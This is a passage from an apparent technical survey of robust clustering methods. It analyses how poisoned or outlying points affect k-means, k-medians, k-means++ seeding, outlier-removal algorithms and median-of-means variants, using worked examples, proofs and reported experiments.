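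With 60 outliers, k-means had the lowest error of the three when the outliers' standard deviation was small. These outliers lie in the middle of the four clusters and can't pull a mean far, so the mean's greater efficiency matters more than the median's resistance to outliers. The order reversed as the outliers spread out.

The experiment with a receding group of 40 outliers is a harder test, because these outliers lie together. When the group is 100 from the origin in a random direction, a typical coordinate is about 30 from the origin, so the group shifts nearly every coordinate of the median by the maximum amount, as poison placed in a corner does. With 100 genuine points in the cluster and σ = 1, the maximum shift is about 0.52 per coordinate, or 1.7 in total. This is well under half the distance between the true centres, which are typically about 7 apart. This fits the reported result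 that the median methods' error levelled off far below that of k-means.

The tests on real data used measurements of printed letters and handwritten digits, with 100 examples from each of three classes and up to 80 outliers from other classes. The hybrid always had the lowest error on the letters A, C and F, whether the outliers were all Js or came from many letters. It also did best on the digits 0, 2 and 5, except when outliers from several classes exceeded 70 per cent of a cluster's size.

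The hybrid also did best on the letters without any outliers, so resistance to contamination can't be the only reason for its advantage there. A later test by Jana, Fan and Kulkarni can separate the effect of outliers from other differences between methods. They clustered 100 examples of each letter, with and without 20 added Rs, and averaged the mislabelling rate over 150 repetitions. The first three methods in the table use a new starting rule, which the next part of this section describes. k-means++ is a common rule that tends to choose starting points far apart.

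| Centres and start | W, V | W, V with Rs | X, M, A | X, M, A with Rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed means, new rule | 27.6% | 26.9% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| Coordinatewise medians, new rule | 32.0% | 31.7% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| Means, new rule | 39.1% | 38.1% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Means, k-means++ | 35.5% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Means, random start | 40.2% | 39.8% | 35.7% | 37.9% |

The Rs slightly reduced every method's error on W and V. On X, M and A, they raised the error by about 1 to 2 percentage points for the means, 3 for the medians and 7 for the trimmed means. The robust methods were still the most accurate, but they already had most of their advantage on clean data. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni attribute this advantage to heavy tails in the letter measurements. They didn't choose the Rs to do damage, so the test is weak evidence about poisoning.

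### A good start and the best solution

The theorem is compatible with the zero breakdown point of k-medians because it applies to the algorithm run from a good start, while the breakdown point concerns the solution with the smallest sum of distances. A single remote point can ruin that solution, but the theorem allows nearly s poisoned points at any distance.

In the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 10, the hybrid is the same as k-medians, because Euclidean and city-block distance are equal on a line. Started from the true centres, it keeps every genuine label correct however far away the single poisoned point is. But once that point is more than 1,000 away, the best solution assigns a centre to it alone. The theorem protects the user only if the algorithm never reaches that solution.

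The assumption of a good start is therefore essential, but a random start often violates it. Suppose four clusters of 100 points are far enough apart that any point in a cluster would be a good starting centre for it. Four random genuine points come from four different clusters only 9.5 per cent of the time. If 40 poisoned points are added to the data, at least one of the four starting centres will be poisoned 32 per cent of the time, and it will stay among the poisoned points if they form a remote group.

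In the main simulation, the starting centres would usually fail the theorem's condition even if one data point were picked from each cluster. A data point is typically 6.3 from its true centre, while half the usual separation is about 3.5. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the hybrid's good results from random starts, though those results are evidence that the hybrid can work outside the theorem's conditions.

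Many random starts would eventually include a good one, but the user would still have to identify it. Choosing the run with the smallest sum of distances may select a captured one, as in the worked example.

In several dimensions, the hybrid's two steps don't even reduce the same sum. The median step minimises the sum of city-block distances, but the assignment step can increase it. In the earlier example with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 2), the hybrid assigns the point (0, 5) to the second centre, which raises this sum by 1. Liu and colleagues point out that alternating methods of this kind lose the usual guarantee that every step improves the objective. Jana and colleagues stop the algorithm when the centres barely move or after 100 rounds.

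Liu and colleagues instead treat the combination as an optimisation problem. The centres minimise the sum of city-block distances, and each point must belong to its nearest centre in Euclidean distance. Their method fixes the labels that look certain, optimises the rest with an integer-programming solver, and repeats. It never returns a worse objective value than it started with, and it often escapes poor solutions of the alternating method. Better optimisation can be a disadvantage against remote poison. On a line, their objective is again that of k-medians, so in the example an optimiser that finds the minimum will move from the correct clusters to the captured solution.

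### Finding a good start

Jana and colleagues left the choice of starting centres open. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni later gave a rule that provably finds good ones by looking for dense neighbourhoods. It needs a lower bound a on the smallest cluster's share of the data. For two clusters, it works as follows:

1. For each data point, find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains a quarter of the minimum cluster size, or an/4 points. The point with the smallest radius becomes the first centre.
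2. Put the an/4 points nearest to this centre in the first group and all other points in the second.
3. In the second group, find the point whose ball containing nearly all of the group is smallest. This point is the candidate for the second centre.
4. Add the radii that cover nearly all of each group, and record the total.
5. Move a small batch of the points nearest to the first centre from the second group to the first, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
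6. Keep the pair of centres with the smallest total.

Step 5 is necessary because the second group initially contains many points from the first centre's cluster. The rule uses a radius that covers nearly all of a group instead of the sum of all distances, so a few remote points can't affect the score. For more than two clusters, the rule fixes one centre and repeats on the remaining points.

If the separation is large enough, all the starting centres are within Δ/3 of the true ones, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. This satisfies the hybrid's starting condition. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni conclude that, on clean sub-Gaussian data in a fixed number of dimensions, both the hybrid and Lloyd's algorithm achieve the best exponent when they start from these centres.

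The guarantee for the starting rule allows much less poison than the guarantee for the algorithm that follows it. The starting rule's limit is a²n/32 poisoned points for two clusters and a²n/(64k) for three or more. For two equal clusters, that is less than 0.8 per cent of the data. For four equal clusters, it is about one point in 4,100, so the guarantee covers no poison at all in a data set of 400, where the hybrid's own theorem allows nearly 100 poisoned points. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni did not try to optimise these limits, so the rule may tolerate more than they proved.

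The algorithm is also slow. Its running time grows as n² and includes a factor of order (k²/a²)^(k−1), which is already about 17 million for four equal clusters, ignoring constants. The experiments used much coarser settings than the theorem requires.

The experiments also give mixed evidence for the rule. On simulated data with two clusters and very heavy tails, Lloyd's algorithm mislabelled 32 per cent of points when started with the rule and 48 per cent when started with k-means++. With three clusters and light tails, it mislabelled 3.4 per cent with the rule and 1.4 per cent with k-means++. Lloyd's algorithm also did better with k-means++ on the letters.

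*Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (2026) bounds the expected cost after a k-means++ start on contaminated data. The bound assumes that the outliers are independent of the genuine points, so it doesn't cover an adversary who sees the data before choosing the outliers.

### Bounds on cost

Other guarantees concern how close points are to their nearest centre instead of how they are labelled. Klochkov, Kroshnin and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Robust k-means Clustering for Distributions with Two Moments*, assume only that the data are independent draws from a distribution with finite variance, which need not contain any real clusters. They aim to choose centres for which the expected squared distance from a new point to the nearest centre is close to the lowest possible.

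The method applies median of means to the cost rather than to the centres. It divides the data into blocks and computes each block's average cost for a candidate set of centres, relative to the cost of one fixed centre. It chooses the candidate set with the lowest median of these relative costs across blocks. Each centre must also be assigned at least a share p/2 of the data, where p is the share in the lightest cluster of the best solution.

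For N points in d dimensions, the cost exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

V(√(kd/(Np)) + √(log(1/δ)/(Np)))

where V is the total variance of the data and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Klochkov and his co-authors also prove that no method can improve the dependence on N and p by more than a constant factor.

The lightest cluster matters because a sample may miss it. In their example, a share 1/N of the distribution lies at √N and the rest at 0. Two centres could reduce the cost to zero, but about 37 per cent of samples of size N contain no point at √N. Any method given only zeros will miss the second centre, and its expected cost stays at 1 however large N is.

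The minimum share also prevents the simplest form of capture, in which a centre ends up with a single poisoned point as its only member. In the example with clusters at 0 and 10, p is one half, so every centre must have at least a quarter of the points. The user has to know p, much as a user of trimmed k-means has to choose how much to discard.

The theorem doesn't cover poisoning. For a 1 per cent chance of failure it uses 85 blocks, and an adversary who can put a point in 43 of them controls the median. The theorem also concerns the exact minimum over all permitted sets of centres, which may be hard to compute.

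*Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds for outliers in any position. Its objective is the sum of unsquared distances from points to their cluster centers, leaving out the z most distant points. If every cluster in the best solution has at least cz points, the method needs only one run of an ordinary k-medians algorithm. If that algorithm is always within a factor of β of the minimum, the method is within a factor of 3β for c = 2 and about 1.4β for c = 10. The factor grows without limit as c approaches 1, where there are as many outliers as points in the smallest cluster.

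A bound on the sum can guarantee that clusters stay apart only if merging them would push the sum above the bound. In the earlier version of the example with spread, each cluster has 100 points, and the correct clustering has a sum of 300 with the single remote poisoned point left out. If the poison captures a centre, the method can leave out one genuine point instead, and the sum is at least 990. Here c = 100 and the factor is about 1.11β, so the bound is about 1.11β × 300. This is less than 990, and so rules out capture, when β is below about 2.97.

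## Choosing starting centres and removing outliers: guarantees on cost

The most popular way to start Lloyd's algorithm is k-means++, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007. It draws the first centre uniformly at random from the data points, then draws each further centre with probability proportional to the point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Squaring the distances makes the rule likely to reach clusters that have no centre yet, but also likely to pick a remote poisoned point.

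### How k-means++ finds the poison

Take the two-cluster example again, with 100 points at 0, 100 at 10 and one poisoned point at −R, and suppose the first centre is at 0. The points at 10 have a total weight of 100 × 10² = 10,000 and the poisoned point has a weight of R². The probability that the next centre is the poison is therefore

R²/(R² + 10,000)

which is one half at R = 100 and 99 per cent at R = 1,000. Ten poisoned points in the same spot reach one half at R ≈ 32.

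Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected cost of the starting centres is at most of order log k times the lowest possible cost. This theorem still holds on poisoned data, but the cost then includes the poisoned points. Once R passes 71, the best k-means solution gives the poison its own centre, so starting with a centre there is good by this measure. Deshpande and Pratap (2023), in *Improved Outlier Robust Seeding for k-means*, point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for the cost of the genuine points alone.

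As in the worked example, a median update can't undo such a start. When R is above 10, a centre that starts on the poison attracts no genuine points, so the median of its cluster stays at the poison.

An obvious change is to weight the draws differently. *An Analysis of Dᵅ seeding for k-means* (Bamas, Nagarajan and Svensson, 2023) studies rules that use the distance raised to a power α, where α = 2 gives k-means++. The table compares four weights, again with the first centre in the cluster at 0. The column for a missed cluster assumes no poison and a typical distance of 1 between points in the same cluster.

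| Weight of each point | Second centre misses the other cluster | Second centre is the poison, R = 100 | Second centre is the poison, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (uniform sampling) | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Distance | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| Squared distance | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Fourth power of distance | 0.01% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Uniform sampling nearly always avoids a single poisoned point, but it often misses clusters. With ten equal clusters, ten uniform draws hit every cluster only about once in 2,800 attempts. Sampling in proportion to unsquared distance is a compromise between uniform and squared-distance sampling. It picks the poisoned point half the time at R = 1,000, the same value at which the best k-medians solution switches to capture.

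Higher powers can lower the k-means cost on clean data. Bamas and colleagues cite experiments in which a power near 4 did so on images of handwritten digits and a power near 20 on mixtures of Gaussians. They also warn that high powers are more sensitive to outliers.

The same is true of the greedy version of k-means++ in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. At each step it draws several candidate centres with probability proportional to squared distance and keeps the one that lowers the cost most. At R = 200, a single draw picks the poison 80 per cent of the time. With two candidates, at least one is the poison 96 per cent of the time, and the greedy rule will keep it, because a centre on the poison lowers the cost by 40,000 and a centre on the cluster at 10 lowers it by only 10,000.

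Experimental results differ on how much this matters in practice. Grunau and Rozhoň (2020), in *Adapting k-means algorithms for outliers*, used records of network connections and spam e-mail, and discarded 10 per cent of the points. Even after ten rounds of Lloyd's algorithm, k-means++ gave consistently higher costs than uniform starts, which they attribute to its preference for outliers. Deshpande and Pratap simulated 20 clusters in a square, with 25 to 100 outliers scattered over the same square, and measured the cost of the starting centres themselves. Uniform starts gave about three times the cost of k-means++. The outliers were no more remote than the clusters were from one another, and a uniform draw misses many of the 20 clusters.

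### What a guarantee on cost means

A fairer objective leaves the outliers out of the cost. In k-means with outliers, the algorithm chooses k centres and z points to discard so as to minimise the sum of squared distances from the remaining points to their nearest centres. Trimmed k-means has the same objective but fixes the fraction of points to discard instead of the number. Computer scientists have mostly studied how close a fast algorithm can come to the minimum cost. An algorithm has an approximation factor of A if its cost, after discarding the z points farthest from its centres, is never more than A times the minimum.

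The approximation factor holds wherever the outliers lie, so it holds even against an adversary who has seen the data. If the adversary added at most z points, one permitted solution discards exactly those points and clusters the rest correctly. The minimum cost is therefore no higher than the cost of the genuine clusters, however far away the poisoned points are.

But a low cost doesn't guarantee correct labels. In the version of the example with spread, half of each cluster's points lie 3 away from its centre, on either side. With z = 1, the correct solution discards the poison and costs 900. If the poison captures a centre, the algorithm can discard one genuine point instead, and the cost is about 5,840, or 6.5 times the minimum. An algorithm with a factor of 9 could return this solution without breaking its guarantee. Among fast (polynomial-time) algorithms that use exactly k centres,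 discard exactly z points and assume nothing about the clusters, the best proven factor for k-means is about 53. For that factor to rule out capture, the clusters would have to be about 31 apart instead of 10.

Without any spread, the minimum is zero, and any finite factor forces the algorithm to find the correct clusters.

### From proofs to practical algorithms

Charikar, Khuller, Mount and Narasimhan introduced this kind of problem in 2001. Their k-medians algorithm has a factor of 4(1 + 1/ε) and discards up to (1 + ε)z points, so allowing 10 per cent more discards than z gives a factor of 44. In 2008, Chen found the first constant-factor algorithm without extra centres or extra discards. Krishnaswamy, Li and Sandeep lowered the k-medians factor to 7.081 in 2018, and Gupta, Moseley and Zhou later lowered it to 6.994, according to *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Capacitated Facility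 Location with Outliers* (2026). The factor of 53 for k-means also comes from the 2018 work. All these algorithms run in polynomial time, but the polynomials are so large that Deshpande and Pratap consider none of them practical.

In *k-means--* (2013), Chawla and Gionis proved that the problem is NP-hard and proposed a simple, practical algorithm much like the one for trimmed k-means. It converges only to a local optimum, which depends on the starting centres.

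Poorly chosen starting centres are hard to correct by discarding points afterwards. Dorabiala, Kutz and Aravkin (2021), in *Robust Trimmed k-means*, argue that methods that cluster first and look for outliers second can't improve a poor k-means result, because the clustering masks the outliers. Trimmed k-means had the same problem when one of its centres started on the poisoned point. It discarded two genuine points and kept the poisoned one.

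Gupta and colleagues analysed a local search for k-means with outliers in 2017. According to Huang, Liu and Ding (2021), in *Is Simple Uniform Sampling Effective for Center-Based Clustering with Outliers*, it has an approximation factor of 274 and may discard on the order of kz log n points when k-means++ is used to speed it up. Later work changed the seeding. Bhaskara, Vadgama and Xu (2019) capped the distances in k-means++. Deshpande, Kacham and Pratap, in *Robust k-means++* (2020), mixed uniform draws with draws weighted by squared distance. Their method picks on the order of kn/z candidate centres, many more than k, and they proved that some k of these have a cost within a constant factor of the minimum.

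### Capping the distances

With a cap Θ, a point's weight in the draw is its squared distance to the nearest centre or Θ, whichever is smaller. Grunau and Rozhoň describe setting Θ to about OPT/z, where OPT is the minimum cost after discarding z points. This limits the total weight of z outliers to about OPT. In the example with spread, OPT is 900 and z is 1, so Θ = 900. After a first centre at 0, the genuine points have a total weight of 10,900, and the poisoned point has a weight of at most 900, however far away it is. The chance of drawing it is therefore at most about 7.6 per cent, compared with 99 per cent at R = 1,000 without the cap.

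Nobody knows OPT in advance, so the algorithm has to try a range of values, each double the last. The cap can also increase the number of points discarded. Bhaskara and colleagues' version with exactly k centres has an approximation factor of order log k, but it may discard on the order of z log k points.

Deshpande and Pratap tried to avoid guessing OPT by setting the cap from the current cost, which they calculate without the z farthest points and divide by z. This cap is much higher than OPT/z while some clusters still have no centre. In the same example, it is 10,900 after the first centre is chosen, so a remote poisoned point has the same weight as all the genuine points together, and the algorithm draws it half the time.

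They state that k draws with this cap give an expected cost of at most order log k times the minimum, while discarding exactly z points. The example without spread is a counterexample, because its minimum cost is zero, but about half the time one of the two centres lands on a remote poisoned point and the cost is 9,900. In their experiments, the rule usually had a lower cost than k-means++, but not always a lower cost than uniform sampling. On network connections with k = 3, the average costs were 4.2 for their rule, 5.4 for k-means++ and 4.0 for uniform sampling, in units of ten million.

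Grunau and Rozhoň's algorithm can also remove a centre that has already landed on the poison. After an initial capped seeding, it repeatedly draws one extra centre, then drops the one of the k + 1 centres whose removal raises the capped cost least. Suppose the centres in the example are at 0 and on the poison, and the extra draw lands at 10. Dropping the centre on the poison raises the cost from 900 to at most 1,800, because the poison can add no more than the cap. Dropping either of the others raises it to 10,900, so the algorithm drops the centre on the poison. Without the cap, it would keep that centre once R exceeded 100.

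They prove that on the order of k/ε such steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, give an approximation factor of order 1/ε while discarding at most (1 + ε)z points. In their experiments, capped seeding lowered the cost by about 40 per cent on average compared with k-means++ and uniform starts, and k extra steps of local search lowered it by about another 12 per cent.

Allowing a few extra discards greatly affects speed. Grunau and Rozhoň illustrate this with points that are all 1 apart, except for one pair in the same spot. If an algorithm uses one centre and keeps only two points, it can reach the minimum cost of zero only by keeping that pair. Finding it among n points takes on the order of n² distance measurements.

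Huang and colleagues show that taking a larger sample can also make uniform sampling work. Suppose there are four clusters of 100 points and 40 poisoned points. A uniform sample of 27 points includes at least one from every cluster with more than 99 per cent probability, along with about 2.5 poisoned points on average. An ordinary algorithm can then cluster the sample, using a few extra centres for the poisoned points. With a larger sample and an algorithm that discards outliers, k centres are enough, provided that the smallest cluster has more than z points. The weakness of this approach is that small clusters require large samples. A cluster with 1 per cent of the data takes about 460 draws to reach with 99 per cent probability.

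### Removing isolated points first

The method in *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering*, which Jiang and Zhou published in May 2026, removes outliers before any centre exists, so a bad start can't hide them. The user supplies z and a number c > 1 such that every cluster in the best solution should have at least cz points. The method has three steps:

1. For each point, find the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour, where K = (c + 1)z/2.
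2. Remove the z points for which this distance is largest.
3. Run an ordinary k-means algorithm on the rest.

K has to be larger than z because an adversary can put all the poisoned points in one place. With ten of them at −R, z = 10 and c = 3, K is 20. Each poisoned point has only nine others beside it, so its 20th neighbour is a genuine point at distance R. Each genuine point has 99 others in the same place, so its 20th neighbour is at distance zero, and the method removes exactly the ten poisoned points. With K = 5, each poisoned point's fifth neighbour would also be at distance zero. If the genuine clusters had any spread, the method would remove genuine points instead.

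For c = 3, where K = 2z, Jiang and Zhou prove that the removal step multiplies the clustering cost by at most 9. Let T be the smallest K-th-neighbour distance among the removed points. Suppose the method removes m points that the best solution keeps and keeps m points that the best solution discards.

In the best solution, the wrongly removed point closest to its centre is at a distance of λT from it. At most 2z points lie within T of this point, but its cluster has at least 3z, so at least z members are T or more away. By the triangle inequality, these members are at least (1 − λ)T from the centre. The best solution therefore costs at least m(1 − λ)²T², since m is at most z. It also costs at least mλ²T², because every wrongly removed point is at least λT from its centre. For any λ, at least one of these bounds is mT²/4 or more.

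The wrongly kept point farthest from the centres is at a distance of δT. At least 2z points lie within T of it, and the best solution keeps at least z of them. Each of those must be at least (δ − 1)T from its centre, so the best solution has a cost of at least m(δ − 1)²T².

The worst case is λ = 1/2 and δ = 3/2, where every bound equals mT²/4. Keeping the wrong points adds at most m(3T/2)² to the cost, and removing the right ones subtracts at least m(T/2)². The net increase is therefore at most 2mT², or eight times mT²/4, so the total is at most nine times the minimum. A larger δ would raise the minimum cost faster than the net increase.

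If the k-means algorithm in the final step has a factor of β on clean data, the whole method has a factor of 9β. A variant adds up the distances to neighbours z + 1 through cz, which uses more information but still skips the z nearest, so that a planted group can't lower its own scores. Both factors improve as the clusters get larger relative to z:

| c | Factor with the K-th neighbour | Factor with the sum |
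|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 4.21 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

These are far below 53, but only because of the condition on cluster size, which an adversary can try to break. In the earlier example, the real clusters have 500, 300 and 50 points, and the planted group has 50. With z = 50, the K-th neighbour of any point in either small group lies outside that group. The method then removes whichever of the two groups is more isolated. The adversary can get the real 50-point cluster removed by placing the planted group slightly closer to a large cluster than the real one is.

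Jiang and Zhou used four large data sets in their experiments. To two of them, on skin colours and particle physics (SUSY), they added 1 per cent of outliers, scattered uniformly over a large cube. In the other two, on space shuttle sensors and network connections, they treated the smallest classes as outliers. The table gives the average cost over ten runs for k-means++, TIKMeans (a sampling method from 2024) and the K-th-neighbour method with c = 3. The skin and SUSY rows are for the wider of two cubes.

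| Data set | k-means++ | TIKMeans | K-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (× 10⁴) | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| SUSY (× 10⁷) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Shuttle (× 10⁴) | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Network connections (× 10⁷) | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The new method beat k-means++ on all four and TIKMeans on one. On the five million SUSY points, it took 13 seconds, compared with 89 for TIKMeans and 10 for k-means++. That speed depends on using a random sample of 70,000 points, because finding every point's neighbours in the full data takes time proportional to n².

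Low cost did not always mean good outlier detection. On the shuttle data, the new method removed on average only 17 per cent of the designated outliers, or about three of 17. On SUSY with the narrower cube, k-means++ found slightly more outliers than the new method (83 per cent against 80) but had a slightly higher cost.

Jiang and Zhou also tried the usual small values of K, from 2 to 10. On the network data, these values raised the average cost from 4.0 to between 4.4 and 4.6, but individual runs varied by more than this increase. On the other data sets, small values did about as well as large ones. There is little reason to use a large K when outliers are scattered. The theory requires a large K because outliers can form tight groups, and these experiments did not plant any such groups.

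### A different kind of adversarial robustness

Some recent clustering algorithms are called "adversarially robust" in another sense. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms for (k, z)-Clustering* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies data that arrive as a stream of insertions and deletions too long to store. (Here z is the power to which distances are raised, and is unrelated to outliers.) The algorithm keeps a small summary of the data and reports k centres after every update. The adversary sees these centres and uses them to choose the next update. Later data can also depend on the reported centres without any malice. For example, if a company puts temporary facilities at those centres, customers may move towards them.

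The reports can reveal the algorithm's random choices. Many streaming methods keep a weighted sample of the data. If a method reports that sample, an adversary can delete those points from the stream, and repeat this until the algorithm has reported all the data. Guo and colleagues avoid this by keeping a data structure that estimates the cost of any set of centres without outputting data points. For both k-means and k-medians, the cost of the centres stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum at all times, with constant probability. Memory grows in proportion to kd, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

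That minimum cost is calculated from every point currently in the stream, including the poisoned ones. In the two-cluster example with R = 500, the cost is by far the lowest when the poison captures a centre, so a streaming algorithm that meets this guarantee with ε = 0.1 must produce that result.

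## Simulations with random outliers

Most published comparisons of robust clustering methods scatter outliers at random and measure how well each method recovers the known clusters. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts the pairs of points that the true grouping and the method's grouping both keep together, subtracts the number expected by chance, and rescales the result so that perfect agreement scores 1 and random labels score about 0. A method that merges two of three equal-sized clusters scores about 0.57.

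### Corrupted points and corrupted entries

Zhao, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Sparse K-spatial-median clustering for high-dimensional data*, combine geometric medians (also known as spatial medians) with a rule that ignores uninformative coordinates. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Move each centre to the geometric median of its points, using all the coordinates.
2. In each coordinate, add up how far the k centres lie from their average. If the total is below a threshold, ignore that coordinate in the next step.
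3. Assign each point to the nearest centre, using Euclidean distance in the remaining coordinates.

To choose the threshold, they shuffle the values within each column of the data, which destroys the clusters but keeps each coordinate's distribution. They then pick the threshold that separates the centres most, relative to the shuffled data.

The simulated data have three clusters of 100 points in 200 dimensions. The true centres differ only in the first ten coordinates, where they lie at −3, 0 and 3. In the contaminated version, each point has a 10 per cent chance of having its noise tripled. Over 100 repetitions, contamination lowered the average ARI from 0.843 to 0.756 for the new method and from 0.784 to 0.475 for k-means.

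The median does not explain this difference. Sparse k-means, which also favours informative coordinates but uses means, scored 0.843 and 0.755. A second method by Zhao and colleagues uses geometric medians with all 200 coordinates and scored 0.473 on the contaminated data, no better than k-means. Medians mattered more when all the noise was heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). In that setting, the sparse methods scored 0.678 with coordinatewise medians, 0.606 with geometric medians and 0.466 with means.

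Even the drop in ARI from 0.843 to 0.756 is weak evidence that the centres moved, because points with tripled noise are harder to label wherever the centres are. Assigning every point to the nearest true centre would give an ARI of about 0.85 on the clean data and 0.77 on the contaminated data, so the sparse methods could not have scored much higher.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced up to 20 per cent of the points with noise centred at the origin, with a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate. These outliers lie about 71 from the origin, in random directions. If 20 of them join a cluster of 80 genuine points, they typically move its mean by about 3, compared with 14 if all 20 were in the same spot.

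A third experiment corrupted single entries instead of whole points. In high dimensions, a small share of bad entries can affect nearly every point. If each entry has probability ε of being bad, a point in d dimensions has at least one bad entry with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ

For d = 200, 87 per cent of points have at least one bad entry at ε = 1 per cent, and the share passes one half at ε = 0.35 per cent. The geometric median's breakdown point is defined by the share of corrupted points, so it gives no guarantee once most points have a bad entry. Trimming whole points doesn't help either, because few points are clean. A coordinatewise median is better suited, since only a share ε of the values in each coordinate are bad.

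Zhao and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the entries in the 190 irrelevant coordinates and up to 5 per cent in the ten informative ones. Practically every point then has a bad entry, but for a method that ignores the irrelevant coordinates, 60 per cent of the points are clean. This probably explains why their method declined only mildly and stayed among the best. The false values also shifted the centres little. They had mean zero and a standard deviation of 3, so replacing 5 per cent of the entries moves the mean of a coordinate only from 3 to 2.85.

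### Median of means inside Lloyd's algorithm

Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020), in *K-bMOM*, adapt Lloyd's algorithm to use median of means. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw many small blocks of points at random, with replacement, so that a point can appear in several blocks.
2. In each block, assign the points to the nearest current centre and compute the mean of each cluster.
3. Add up the squared distances in each block from the points to these new means.
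4. Find the block with the median sum, and use its means as the centres for the next round.

After 50 rounds, the algorithm averages the centres from the last ten and labels the whole data set. The starting rule similarly runs k-means++ in every block and keeps the centres from the block with the median sum. In both cases the median only selects a block, and the centres are ordinary means or data points from that block.

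The method therefore needs most blocks to be free of outliers. A block of m points is clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. This exceeds one half for blocks of up to 34 points when 2 per cent of the data are outliers, but only for blocks of up to six when 10 per cent are. Drawing with replacement helps a little. With many blocks of 20, the method then tolerates 3.4 per cent outliers, compared with 2.5 per cent in the worst case for blocks that don't overlap.

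But the blocks can't be too small, because the update needs at least two points from every cluster in each block. With five clusters, a block must have at least ten points, and most blocks of ten are clean only if fewer than 6.7 per cent of the data are outliers.

Brunet-Saumard and colleagues first tested rules for choosing the starting centres, using three clusters of 300 points in two dimensions. They created scattered outliers by multiplying the coordinates of 27 points by 20, and grouped outliers by adding 27 points as a distant cluster. They repeated each test 300 times and measured how many genuine points were labelled correctly using the starting centres.

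| Starting rule | Scattered outliers | Grouped outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 75% | 76% |
| k-means++ | 34% | 66% |
| k-means++ with unsquared distances | 73% | 81% |
| k-means++ in blocks, median block | 95% | 94% |

Scattered outliers did more damage to k-means++ than grouped ones, even though the pulls of scattered outliers on a mean partly cancel. Once k-means++ picks a centre in a distant group, it is unlikely to pick another point from that group, so the group usually gets only one centre. Scattered outliers are far from one another, so k-means++ can pick them for all three centres.

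The block rule still missed a cluster in about one run in ten. With 3 per cent outliers and blocks of 18 points, about 58 per cent of the blocks are clean, meaning they contain no outliers. If every contaminated block has a higher sum than every clean one, the median block has a higher sum than about 86 per cent of the clean blocks. The rule can therefore select a clean block with badly placed centres.

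The main comparison used 1,500 three-dimensional points in five clusters. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues multiplied the coordinates of 30 points by 10 or −10 and repeated the test 50 times. K-PDTM, another robust method, computes centres from nearest neighbours.

| Method | ARI from a k-means++ start | ARI from the block start |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| City-block k-medians | 0.38 | 0.84 |
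| Trimmed k-means | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| K-PDTM | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| K-bMOM | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Changing the start improved k-means far more than replacing its means with medians did. From the k-means++ start, k-medians did even worse than k-means.

The settings may also have favoured K-bMOM. Brunet-Saumard and colleagues write that all the methods started from the same k-means++ centres, but their list of settings gives these centres for every method except K-bMOM, whose algorithm uses the block start. They gave trimmed k-means the exact number of outliers, but limited it to five iterations per run.

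K-bMOM's score fell to 0.91 when the clusters had unequal sizes, and to 0.79 when they also had unequal spreads. With unequal sizes, the two smallest clusters had 100 points each, and only about one in eight blocks of 20 points contains at least two points from every cluster. K-bMOM also takes more work per round. With 500 blocks of 20, it labels 10,000 points, while a pass of Lloyd's algorithm labels 1,500, although the blocks can run in parallel.

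This method easily avoids outliers ten times too far out, because one typically adds hundreds to a block's sum, and a clean block of 20 has a sum of roughly 30. But a poisoned point only 2 from a centre adds at most 4, so the median block may well contain it, and the block's means then shift towards it.

Brunet-Saumard and colleagues also prove a bound that holds wherever the outliers lie, as long as there are at most a quarter as many outliers as blocks and the genuine data are bounded. The bound applies to an idealised version of the method that finds the exact minimum of the median cost over all possible centres. Its constant is 512, so with five clusters it is too loose to be useful unless there are more than about 100,000 points.

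### Convex clustering with median of means

Convex clustering doesn't require the analyst to choose k. It gives each data point xᵢ a movable copy uᵢ and minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − uᵢ‖² + (γ/2) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

The first term holds each copy near its data point, and the second pulls neighbouring copies together. Copies that end up together form a cluster. The objective has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on a starting guess.

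De, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Clustering Redefined*, change both terms. At every step, their method, COMET, divides the data into random blocks, finds the block whose average cost in the first term is the median, and pulls only that block's copies towards their data points. In the second term, it caps the squared distance between two copies, so that copies far apart no longer attract each other. At the end, it links copies within a small distance of each other and treats each connected group as a cluster. It labels groups smaller than half the average size as noise.

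The median and the cap make the objective non-convex, so COMET loses the guarantee of a single minimum.

De and colleagues added noise points drawn uniformly from the smallest box containing the data, and scored only the original points. On 42 brain tissue samples of five types, each with 5,597 measurements, COMET scored 0.65 both without noise and with 20 per cent noise (eight added points). Ordinary convex clustering fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, so median of means had little damage to prevent. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with 683 cases, ordinary convex clustering improved from 0.79 to 0.82, while COMET stayed at 0.88.

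COMET had the highest average ARI on seven of 15 real data sets with 10 per cent noise. An earlier version of k-means based on median of means beat ordinary k-means on six of the 15, lost on five and tied on four.

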